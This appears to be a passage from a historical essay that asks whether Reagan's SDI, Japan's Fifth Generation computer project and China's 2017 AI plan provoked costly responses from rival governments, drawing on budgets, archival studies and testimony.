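If that was the plan, SDI was a cost-imposing strategy. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990) traces the thinking behind such strategies to a report that Andrew Marshall wrote in April 1972 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Marshall saw the rivalry with the Soviet Union as an essentially endless competition in which both sides had limited resources. He argued that the United States should consider how buying a weapon would affect that competition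 before buying it, and should try to reach its goals for less than the Soviet Union spent to reach its own.

Cost imposition goes further and is meant to provoke a response. Brookings' *Winning The Peace Through Cost Imposition* describes the aim as a favourable "hardship differential", which depends on the size of each economy as well as the amounts spent. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, an American programme costing $3 billion a year would burden the Soviet Union more than the United States once it provoked more than $1.5 billion a year in extra Soviet spending. That figure excludes spending the Soviet Union would have done anyway and spending that buys something useful.

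The strategist therefore has to predict how a particular rival will react. According to Balzer (2024), Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus, who had studied Soviet habits closely, concluded that the German invasion of 1941 had left the Soviet Union inclined to spend heavily on air defence, which had its own powerful branch of the armed forces. An American bomber could exploit that inclination. CSBA, a Washington research group, credits the B-1 bomber with forcing the Soviet military to invest in air defences at the expense of offensive weapons.

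A missile shield was a less promising way to impose costs, because a rival can respond by adding decoys or missiles, which may be cheaper than the shield. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, recognised this in February 1985, when he said that the United States should deploy a defence only if expanding it cost less than the measures needed to defeat it. If SDI failed that test, an arms race over it would strain the United States more than the Soviet Union.

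Probably no one designed SDI to exhaust the Soviet economy, either. Marshall had been urging his ideas on defence secretaries for years, but Caspar Weinberger did not make "competitive strategies" a major theme of the Pentagon until February 1986, almost three years after the speech. The White House's *U.S. National Security Strategy*, which Reagan signed in May 1982, called for forcing the Soviet Union to bear the brunt of its economic failings, but it also listed restraint in Soviet military spending among its aims, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to provoke more spending. Reagan also offered to share the finished defence with Moscow.

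Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas, the programme's chief scientist, disagreed, saying "there was no sting, there was no plan". Yonas knew how little the programme had achieved, though he might not have known everything McFarlane intended. But McFarlane had hoped to trade the research for cuts in Soviet missiles, and that trade would have saved the Soviet Union money. Some officials may have hoped in 1983 that SDI would strain the Soviet economy, but the idea that this was its purpose became popular mostly after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

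### The Soviet decision of July 1985

For years the evidence on the Soviet response came mainly from memoirs that contradicted each other. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used a better source, the papers of Vitalii Kataev. Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept official documents and notes of meetings.

The papers show that the Soviet response started slowly. Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's speech within days, but the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about the American plan. The commission did ask a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons, and the group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had their own reasons for doubt, since they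 had ended Terra-3, a large programme of lasers for missile defence, in 1978 after it failed to perform.

Soviet officials reacted much faster to hardware. On 13 November 1984 the United States tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt. The American missile was not part of SDI. The Soviet designers needed only to argue that the Americans were building such a weapon, and they did not claim to be responding to SDI.

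Velikhov's report had little effect on the weapons designers, many of whom were delighted by SDI. M. I. Gerasev, of the Soviet Institute for the USA and Canada, recalled that they "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds". The sceptical reports even helped them by also recommending further research on beam weapons. By the summer of 1985 the industry had combined its proposals into one large package. Political leaders worried about the burden of military spending, but those with doubts about missile defence had no alternative to offer. They also feared that the United States was about to abandon the limits on missiles in the SALT II treaty.

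The Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the package of two programmes on 15 July 1985. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered defences on the ground, including new systems for Moscow and short-range weapons to protect missile silos. SK-1000, under the ministry that built rockets and spacecraft, covered defences in space and weapons against satellites. The aim was to have the technology for a defence with several layers by 1995, in case the Soviet Union needed one. The decision did not commit the government to deploying such a defence, and most of the projects were studies due to report by the end of the decade.

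Many of the larger projects were years older than SDI.

| Project | Origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A-135, missile defence of Moscow | approved in 1978 | entered trial service in December 1989 |
| Energia rocket and Buran shuttle | 1970s | Energia first flew in May 1987 |
| Skif, laser weapon in space | 1976 | mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped that year |
| Kaskad, interceptors in space | 1976 | in doubt by 1990, then probably cancelled |
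| Naryad-V, missile against satellites | new in 1985 | one flight test, in November 1990 |
| Kamin, space mines | new in 1985 | in doubt by 1990, then probably cancelled |

SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet rocket and satellite under development, as well as the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled them with the response to SDI to get more reliable funding. The enormous SK-1000 budget therefore overstates the Soviet response to SDI, since it largely covered the existing space programme.

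The most expensive item, Energia and Buran, was a response to the American Space Shuttle rather than to SDI. By one account it cost 16.5 billion roubles, more than four times what the Moon landing programme had cost by 1973, without adjusting for changes in prices. Soviet analysts could not see how the Shuttle would pay for itself and suspected that it had a hidden military purpose, so their government approved a counterpart in 1976. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988. If an American space project led the Soviet Union into wasteful imitation, the Shuttle is a better candidate than SDI, though by 1976 the Americans were already building the Shuttle rather than just announcing it.

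SDI's own influence is clearest in Skif. In 1984 its designers still had no laser suitable for space and planned to fly a demonstration craft by the end of 1987. The decision of July 1985 moved the flight forward to 1986, although this meant launching a mock-up with little working equipment. The industry wanted to prove that it could build large spacecraft and so justify the rest of the package. The mock-up was not ready in time, and by then arms control had become more important to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985. After he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, officials removed anything from the mission that might look like a weapons test. The 37-metre craft launched on 15 May 1987 but fell into the Pacific because of a guidance error. By September, work on its successor had stopped.

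### The turn to cheaper countermeasures

Two days after the Reykjavik meeting ended, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. By July 1987 the military and industry had prepared two programmes. One would make missiles harder to destroy by shortening the time their engines burned, spinning them so that a laser could not heat one spot, and adding decoys. Designers also studied missiles with as many as ten second stages, which would separate into many targets early in the flight. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the satellites that the American defence depended on.

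According to Soviet estimates that Podvig found, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since SK-1000 included much that was unrelated to SDI, and Kontseptsiya-R excluded the changes to missiles. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) put the cost of the countermeasures at no more than 5 percent of the cost of the Soviet Union's SDI-like programme. By either figure, the Soviet Union could respond to an American missile defence for a small fraction of the cost of building its own.

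The Soviet government carried out little of even this cheaper response. It planned to modify its missiles only if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and it never modified them. An improved anti-satellite weapon entered service in April 1991, but Russia retired it in August 1993. The Albatros project began in February 1987 as a new intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead that could evade defences. It came from the only missile design bureau that had no intercontinental missile in development. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the warhead survived, and Russia tested it again in 2004.

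Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI is unlikely to have measurably strained the economy, because the expensive projects predated SDI and most of the new ones never got beyond research. He considers Soviet cost figures so unreliable that he judges each programme's scale mainly by the hardware that engineers built and flew. This method could miss spending on laboratories and salaries, but a programme large enough to bankrupt the Soviet Union should have produced more hardware than a failed mock-up and a few test flights.

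### What the CIA saw

American estimates of total Soviet military spending also show no surge after Reagan's speech. In February 1983, a month before the speech, a Boston Globe article preserved by the Reagan Library reported a dispute inside the intelligence agencies. Weinberger had told Congress that Soviet defence spending had grown by 5 percent a year for a decade, but CIA analysts had concluded that the growth was slower. According to Arms Control Wonk, their revised estimate was that it had levelled off in 1975. Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI gives the revised rate as 1.3 percent a year for about a decade, with weapons purchases almost flat over that period.

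Soviet leaders seem to have been restraining the military budget before Reagan took office, and they did not abandon that restraint when he announced SDI. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg cites a similar judgement that Soviet leaders had capped the budget's growth before Gorbachev came to power.

The estimates do show faster growth later. According to FitzGerald, the CIA came to believe that Soviet military spending rose by 4.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1987. The CIA attributed the rise to decisions made before July 1985, although someone who credits SDI with ruining the Soviet Union could point to the decision made that month. The timing supports the CIA's explanation. The Soviet Union had begun replacing its long-range missiles around 1983 with models that designers had started years before. Research approved in the middle of 1985 could not have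 caused that year's increase, though it may have contributed to the increases in the next two years.

CIA analysts made these estimates largely by counting weapons and multiplying by what each would cost. This way they could detect a new fleet of missiles fairly well, but they were much worse at detecting extra research, where a response to SDI would have appeared first. However, an increase in research too small to show up in the total would have done little damage to the economy. If the military took about 15 percent of Soviet output, as the CIA believed in the mid-1980s, adding 1 percent to the military budget would have used about 0.15 percent of output.

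Marshall thought the CIA had understated the burden of Soviet military spending. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) discusses his and Abram Shulsky's criticism of the agency's work. They accepted that analysts had noticed the slowdown in Soviet growth by the 1960s, but complained that "the numbers did not convey any sense of crisis". If Marshall and Shulsky were right, military spending may well have done great harm to the Soviet economy. But the burden had built up over decades, so a higher estimate of it does not make SDI any more likely to have been the cause.

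SDI was also a small part of Reagan's military build-up. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, American defence spending rose from 5.0 percent of national output in 1980 to 6.3 percent in 1986. SDI cost roughly $3 billion a year in its first decade, less than a tenth of one percent of national output. Soviet planners who felt under pressure had many new American aircraft, submarines and missiles to worry about, which, unlike SDI, could already be used in a war.

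### The case that the pressure was real

People who think SDI had real influence can point to how much Gorbachev talked about it. Shortly before Reykjavik he told colleagues that a new stage of the arms race was beyond Soviet strength and that "we will lose". At the summit he and Reagan nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to laboratories. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms-control agency, counted him making this demand twenty times on the final afternoon alone. It seems unlikely that Gorbachev would have risked such an agreement over a programme he considered harmless.

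Yonas quotes briefings in which Gorbachev's military advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defence, and that the Americans expected their system to let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. The advisers had the usual motives to exaggerate the threat. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas that Gorbachev was convinced the United States had already developed effective technology.

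Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, shows that many Soviet officials expected SDI to produce "space-strike weapons", which could hit targets on the ground without warning, so some of their fear was unrelated to a missile shield. The American analysts Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough to stop missiles could also set cities on fire. A panel of physicists told the State Department in March 1986 that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. If Soviet officials were worried about space-strike weapons, it made sense for them to keep paying for anti-satellite weapons even after they had decided that their missiles could get through any shield. Westwick also finds that Soviet negotiators kept objecting to SDI until 1989, two years after Gorbachev had supposedly stopped worrying about it.

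Several Russians later said SDI had done serious damage. McFarlane recalled that Vladimir Lukin, later Russia's ambassador in Washington, told him it had brought the Soviet catastrophe forward by about five years. Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist on the United States, claimed that 99 percent of Russians believed the Americans had won the Cold War through Reagan's insistence on SDI. M. A. Gareev, a deputy head of the Soviet General Staff, said the Soviet Union had spent tens of times more than the Americans on such programmes.

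The Soviet scientists closest to the subject disagreed. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, called the idea that SDI brought down the Soviet Union "nonsense", but also admitted that "we Russians overbought it". Vitaly Shlykov, of Soviet military intelligence, claimed that nobody had even considered a practical response, but Kataev's papers show that he was wrong. All these witnesses had a stake in the question. Sagdeev and Velikhov had argued against imitating SDI, and generals who had lost their country and much of their budget had reason to blame a foreign plot.

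The testimony in favour of SDI is weaker evidence for the claim about spending than it first appears. Gareev was discussing Soviet work on beam weapons, including an X-ray laser test in the 1970s, long before Reagan's speech. Trofimenko described what Russians believed, and Lukin did not say how the damage happened. Gorbachev, in his remark before Reykjavik, was explaining why he wanted to avoid a race. If he accepted arms control because he could not afford to match the Americans, that would matter a great deal, but it would be an example of the discouragement effect, which is incompatible with the claim that he bankrupted his country by racing.

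Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, judges that SDI gave Gorbachev a strong reason to negotiate, alongside a growing economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western policies, but that he would probably have tried to end the Cold War without it. Podvig thinks that SDI made negotiation harder by strengthening the Soviet officials who opposed it. In his view, Gorbachev pressed Reagan to limit SDI partly because he could not restrain his own defence industry while the American programme continued. These accounts disagree about diplomacy, but either could be right even if SDI put little strain on the Soviet budget.

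### The rigged interception tests

The American government did once plan to deceive Moscow about missile defence. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army launched a target from California and tried to hit it with an interceptor fired from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not strike a target directly. This one had an infrared sensor and had to destroy the target by colliding with it.

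The Army ran four missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984. For the first two, it planned to set off explosives on the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, says the aim was to influence Soviet perceptions of American missile defence and the arms-control talks. The deception was meant to convince Moscow that the United States had learned to hit one missile with another.

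The deception became public in August 1993, when former officials told the New York Times about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed their claim that Weinberger had approved the plan. Scientists who had worked on the project also alleged that the Army had rigged the fourth test, in June 1984, to persuade Congress to keep funding the project. The Army had presented that test as its first success.

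GAO found evidence of the deception plan but no evidence that the successful test was rigged. The deception had not affected the results of the first two tests, and the Pentagon had dropped it before the third. The records of the fourth test were consistent with a real collision, in which the interceptor found the target with its own sensor rather than by following a hidden beacon. GAO also found that the Army had made the target brighter in infrared, which helped the sensor, without telling Congress, and that Congress had never heard about the deception plan.

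The first test took place in February 1983, six weeks before Reagan's speech, so the Army cannot have devised the deception plan to support SDI. GAO did not examine Soviet budgets, and nobody has traced a Soviet spending decision to the plan. Anyone is unlikely to, because the first three interceptors missed and the deception never made a miss look like a hit. If any of these tests alarmed Moscow, it was probably the fourth, which gave Soviet officials real evidence of a hit.

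Yonas suggests that the CIA may have been another source of false information. In the early 1980s it deliberately passed flawed technical data to Soviet agents who were trying to obtain Western technology. Yonas wonders whether this contributed to the alarming briefings that Gorbachev received, but he has no document connecting them. Soviet weapons designers had enough reason of their own to exaggerate American progress.

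### How much of the claim holds

The first premise, that the rival believes the announcement, is only partly true here. Soviet leaders took SDI seriously as a sign of American intentions, but the scientists they consulted doubted that it would work before the end of the century. The people who presented it as an urgent threat would often have received the money for a response.

SDI probably increased some Soviet spending, as the second premise requires. It helped the Soviet defence industry win approval for new projects and speed up old ones, and Skif is a well-documented example. But the evidence does not show the much larger increase needed to damage the economy.

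Some research was a reasonable precaution, since nobody in 1985 could be certain that the Americans would fail. The Soviet Union also avoided the most expensive commitment by not deciding to deploy anything. Copying SDI was harder to justify. Velikhov and his colleagues had been pointing out since 1983 that countermeasures would be cheaper, yet the government spent about two years on an imitation before it adopted a coordinated plan for countermeasures. To that extent the Soviet Union overspent by its own standards, though nobody has been able to say by how much.

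By 1994 the United States had invested about $30 billion in SDI. Oleg Baklanov, who ran much of the Soviet defence industry, had expected the Americans to make "enormous and ultimately worthless expenditures" on it. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev told Reagan that he was free to deploy the system but was probably wasting his money.

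## How governments answered Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a plan for a new kind of computer at an international conference in Tokyo. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with many thousands of components. The fifth was meant to understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and reason about problems. By early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes, and people have described each as a response to Japan's.

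### What Japan set out to build

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. Japan's researchers based their project on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. If it is told that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can conclude that Anna is Clara's grandmother. A hard problem may need millions of these steps, which engineers call inferences, so the researchers also pursued machines with many processors that could work on different inferences at the same time.

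According to charts attached to *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo by the US Intelligence Community Staff, the project's finished machine would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. A translation system would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words, be 90 percent accurate, and cost at most 30 percent as much as human translators. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a survey from about 1984, reports that the project's first machine was designed for 30,000 inferences a second. The finished machine would therefore have to be at least 3,000 times as fast.

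Work began in April 1982 at a new institute with 40 researchers on loan from industry. Early reports put the cost at about $850 million over ten years, assuming companies would match the government's money. By 1989 the reported figure had grown, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the Moon landing. The government actually spent only about ¥8 billion (roughly $35 million) in the first three years and a little over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) in total. The companies supplied people but little cash.

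MITI was also funding a separate project, priced at $200 million in the American memo, to build a very fast scientific computer of a more conventional kind. Gaines complained that much of the press had lumped the two together. *Fifth Generation Supercomputers* (1985), an American report, combined them deliberately while acknowledging that Japan kept them apart. The fast scientific computer threatened an established American business, while the nearest equivalents to the Fifth Generation machines served a tiny specialist market, so anyone who confused the two projects would have thought the AI project much closer to commercial success than it was.

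### Why the plan was credible

Japan had not yet spent much on the project, so the announcement was not a costly signal. People believed it because, as Gaines explains, Japan's record in cars and semiconductors had made its plans in high technology credible. In the late 1970s MITI had brought Japanese companies together to improve their chip-making, and by 1981 they were taking the market for memory chips from American firms.

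MITI's record in software was much worse. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes a joint company that MITI set up in 1966, with a ¥2 billion subsidy and 200 engineers, to create a common language for computers from different manufacturers. It failed completely, and MITI closed it in 1972. A ¥7.5 billion project to automate software production, begun in 1976, yielded about 20 programming tools that few people outside the project used. Many of the tools relied on an unpopular language and a way of working that was already going out of date.

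The Fifth Generation depended on new software at least as much as on new chips, so these failures were a better guide to its prospects than Japan's success with memory chips. A foreign government making a reasonable effort could have learned of most of the failures in 1981. Japan's chip makers had also been catching up with an existing product, whereas nobody had built the kind of machine MITI was proposing.

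### Strategic Computing

The main American response was Strategic Computing, a programme on which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the programme to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. DARPA had cut its support for basic research in the mid-1970s, and Kahn made a larger budget a condition of taking the job in 1979. By 1982 his office had $82 million. He wanted much more because he thought chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. His proposal reached Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director, in autumn 1981, just as Japan was presenting its own plan.

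Cooper did not consider the Japanese project a major threat. He and Kahn visited Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and following the wrong technical path. But Cooper saw that he could use the project to win money from Congress. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. In the next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, though the main areas of research hardly changed. That version also included three projects for the armed forces, because Cooper wanted clear military uses. In the final plan, in October 1983, such projects drove the research, with one for each service: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army (in place of an underwater one), an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system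 for the Navy.

Officials elsewhere in the government showed little urgency. When a White House committee on supercomputers met in January 1983, fifteen months after the Tokyo conference, its members could not agree on what to do. The official who wrote the intelligence memo saw no strong commitment to "any concentrated reaction to the potential Japanese computer project".

Congress was more worried, partly because of the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, a technology Americans had invented. He gave a congressional committee the same warning and named DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research, and two companies he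 had helped found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won Strategic Computing contracts.

Many of Feigenbaum's colleagues thought he was exaggerating. Malcolm Peltu, a writer on computing, published an article in 1983 called "The Dangers of Fifth-Generation Ballyhoo". But Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and recommended giving it much more than the $50 million the agency wanted for the first year. Cooper encouraged these fears. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

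DARPA's leaders exaggerated a Japanese threat that they did not fear themselves, but many of the politicians who voted for the money did fear it, so Japan's announcement probably raised US spending. Strategic Computing added an average of about $100 million a year to DARPA's budget, and Roland and Shiman judge that the Japanese threat was the most effective argument for persuading Congress to fund it. Kahn would probably have won some increase anyway, because his budget was already recovering and Reagan was expanding military research.

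### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies reacted sooner than their government. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was so alarmed by the Japanese plan that he wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly because of his appeals, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. The meeting led to a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. By 1985 its budget was close to $70 million.

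We can trace MCC back to the announcement through a person who reacted to it and companies that acted within months. But people were already worried about Japanese chips before the Fifth Generation project. The Pentagon had started a joint chip programme with six large contractors in 1979, so American companies might well have formed some kind of consortium without the Tokyo conference.

British ministers set up a committee in 1982 under John Alvey of British Telecom. Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords in April 1983 that the industry had asked for it because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The resulting Alvey Programme was to cost £350 million over five years, with about £200 million from the government and the rest from companies. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asks why Margaret Thatcher's ministers, who preached withdrawal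 from the market, paid for research in one of the fastest-growing parts of British industry.

When Japan announced its plan, Britain already had a minister for information technology, and its research council had funded work on distributed computing since 1977, but it had no programme near Alvey's size. British officials attended the Tokyo conference and the Alvey committee began work a few months later, which suggests that the programme was a real response to the Japanese plan.

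ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, is a weaker example of a response to Japan. Treleaven says in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the Community set it up in response to the Tokyo conference, as Britain did with Alvey. But Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun discussing joint research before the conference with Europe's largest electronics companies, which were worried about American competitors as well as Japanese ones. The Japanese plan did not give him the idea, though it may have helped him persuade national governments. The first phase of ESPRIT began in 1984 with a budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the unit that preceded the euro), half from the Community and half from companies.

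### What they copied

Treleaven, of University College London, thought the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before 1981, he recalled, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Afterwards, joint projects between companies and universities became the standard way to spend public research money. The Europeans copied MITI's plans for a thinking machine less than its method of bringing competitors together, which had already worked for memory chips.

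The Americans at first copied some of Japan's technical approach. In his plan of May 1983, Kahn promised to speed up logic machines from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. The plan also included work on a type of parallel design that Americans had improved but not exploited, and that the Japanese had since taken up. But these were only two of eleven lines of research on computer design, and others, such as processing radar and sonar signals, had obvious military uses.

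Britain also spread its money across several fields. Hansard (1988) lists knowledge-based systems, software engineering and advanced chips among the Alvey programme's main strands. Chips received the most money, while knowledge-based systems, the strand closest to the Japanese project, received a small share. ESPRIT also funded research on office equipment and factory automation.

The responders spread their funding across several approaches, which protected them if Japan had chosen badly. None tried to beat the rival design on every measure, as the United States had with its supersonic airliner. The breadth of their funding also suggests that many of them saw the Japanese project mainly as a chance to fund research they already wanted.

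### What the money bought

Japan's project fell well short of its announcement. When its researchers demonstrated their work in the United States in October 1989, their machine had 64 processors instead of the 1,000 first promised, and it could not hold a conversation. American scientists there were still impressed by how well it combined parallel processing with logic programming. By 1992 the researchers had built machines with up to 512 processors, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted to buy a specialised one. A foreign scientist who reviewed the project in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* thought the original announcement had raised expectations the project could never have met.

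Strategic Computing did not produce a thinking machine either. Its self-driving vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners estimated that this would need an expert system applying 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems applied 50 to 100. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at about 20 kilometres an hour. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s, though related work at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars. The research on parallel computers went better, and DARPA continued it under the name "high-performance computing" after giving up on machine intelligence.

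DARPA had heard good criticism of the plan early. In December 1984, a year after Congress approved the programme, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the programme's military uses. Two members of the panel dissented. Robert Everett, who helped to build the American air-defence computer system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who led the software development for IBM's most important computers of the 1960s, feared that a generation of young scientists would waste their time on "unripe real problems". He instead recommended more powerful microcomputers, which the market was already helping to develop.

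Brooks was right about where computing was going. Roland and Shiman note that competition over personal computers funded far more research than Strategic Computing did, and in directions Kahn had not expected. Starting the programme in 1983 was still defensible, because it covered several technologies and nobody knew which would succeed. Spending so much of the next few years on battlefield expert systems is harder to defend, after two such experienced engineers had explained why AI was not ready.

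In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. He wonders what would have happened if the programme had supported networks instead. The comparison fairly shows what DARPA missed, but it doesn't show that DARPA should have known better, since few people in 1983 foresaw anything like the web. Kahn, however, had more reason than most to see the potential of networks, because he had helped design the internet's protocols.

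Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that research funding alone cannot build a high-technology industry. The programme had trained many skilled people and improved cooperation between companies and universities, but its overall effect seemed disappointing. If it was meant to protect British industry from foreign competition, it failed in at least one important case, when the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 percent of ICL in 1990. ICL was Britain's largest computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey.

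MCC's members invested about $300 million over its first eight years. Its best-known AI project was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use. The project was still far from complete when it became a separate company in the mid-1990s. Each member could choose which projects to pay for and could leave if dissatisfied, as several did, so it risked much less than a government that had committed to a ten-year plan.

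### The funding decline

Commercial use of AI, as well as Japan's announcement, contributed to the enthusiasm for the technology in the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation had been using an expert system to configure customers' orders since 1980 and reported large savings, which encouraged other companies to try expert systems. Many bought specialised computers to run them. The market for these computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Companies also found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date.

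Public money for AI fell at about the same time. A 1985 deficit-reduction law had already disrupted Strategic Computing. In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted the value of expert systems, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI research sharply. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that a British committee had asked for a $1.5 billion successor to Alvey. Ministers provided far less and encouraged companies to apply to ESPRIT.

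AI researchers call this period an "AI winter". Around 1984, Gaines had asked whether people were overselling the Fifth Generation, as they had oversold AI in the 1960s, and whether there would be another backlash. The responses to Japan probably made the decline steeper, because officials had won their budgets by promising robots and electronic co-pilots within ten years. Students who had entered the field while money was plentiful then had to compete for much less of it. However, government support for computing as a whole did not decline. DARPA moved much of its money into parallel computers, and the European Community doubled ESPRIT's budget in 1988.

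### Spending on each side

The figures below use the exchange rates of the time and are only approximate.

| Programme | Period | Total | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | $400 million | nearly all |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1 billion | all |
| MCC | 1983–91 | $300 million | little |
| Alvey | 1983–88 | $530 million | $300 million |
| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–88 | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

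The four responses together cost about $3 billion, more than seven times what Japan spent. The ratio falls to a little under five if we count only public money, which is the fairer comparison. But the combined economies of the United States and the European Community were about five times the size of Japan's, so both sides spent a similar share of their output. If we add MITI's $200 million project for a fast scientific computer, which overlapped with some of the Western research, Japan spent a larger share than its rivals.

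The announcement also caused less spending than these totals suggest. Much of the money went to chips, software and parallel computers, which the responding governments had reasons to support anyway, and ESPRIT would probably have existed without the Tokyo conference. The spending most clearly due to the announcement was Alvey's public budget of about $60 million a year and some part of Strategic Computing's $100 million a year. These sums were far too small to strain Britain or the United States, and Japan gained nothing from them. Japan had invited foreign scientists to the conference and published its results openly, so it was probably not trying to exhaust its competitors.

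Those who responded to the Fifth Generation misjudged the threat more than they misjudged how much to spend. IBM stayed out of MCC, reportedly because it was wary of antitrust trouble, and lost nothing to the Japanese project. But it lost about $8 billion in 1993, largely because customers were replacing its big machines with networks of the small, powerful computers that Brooks had recommended in 1984.

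## How governments have answered each other's AI programmes since 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Japan's Fifth Generation project, presented in 1981, had also aimed to lead the world in a new kind of computing. American officials and contractors reacted to China's plan much as their predecessors had reacted to Japan's in the 1980s.

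### China's 2017 plan and the American answer

The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, with a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan by then. It also wanted laws and ethical rules for AI. But it set no overall research budget, so foreign governments learned China's goals and deadlines but not how much it would spend.

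The industrial target was more modest than the slogan. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* puts the target at about $190 billion in today's money and compares it with commercial forecasts of the AI market in 2030, which are $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. A government that expected AI to soon do all the work people do, as believers in AGI expect, would surely have set a higher target.

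China's 2017 AI plan was partly an answer to foreign events. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. Between the two matches, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a strategy for federal research. These papers were closer to a programme announcement than AlphaGo, which was a demonstrated result. They cannot have started Chinese AI policy, because Chinese ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, several months earlier. That plan came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, so AlphaGo may have had some influence on it.

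In Washington, defence contractors were among the first to respond. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank compared the AI contest to the space race. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission asked the government to increase the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

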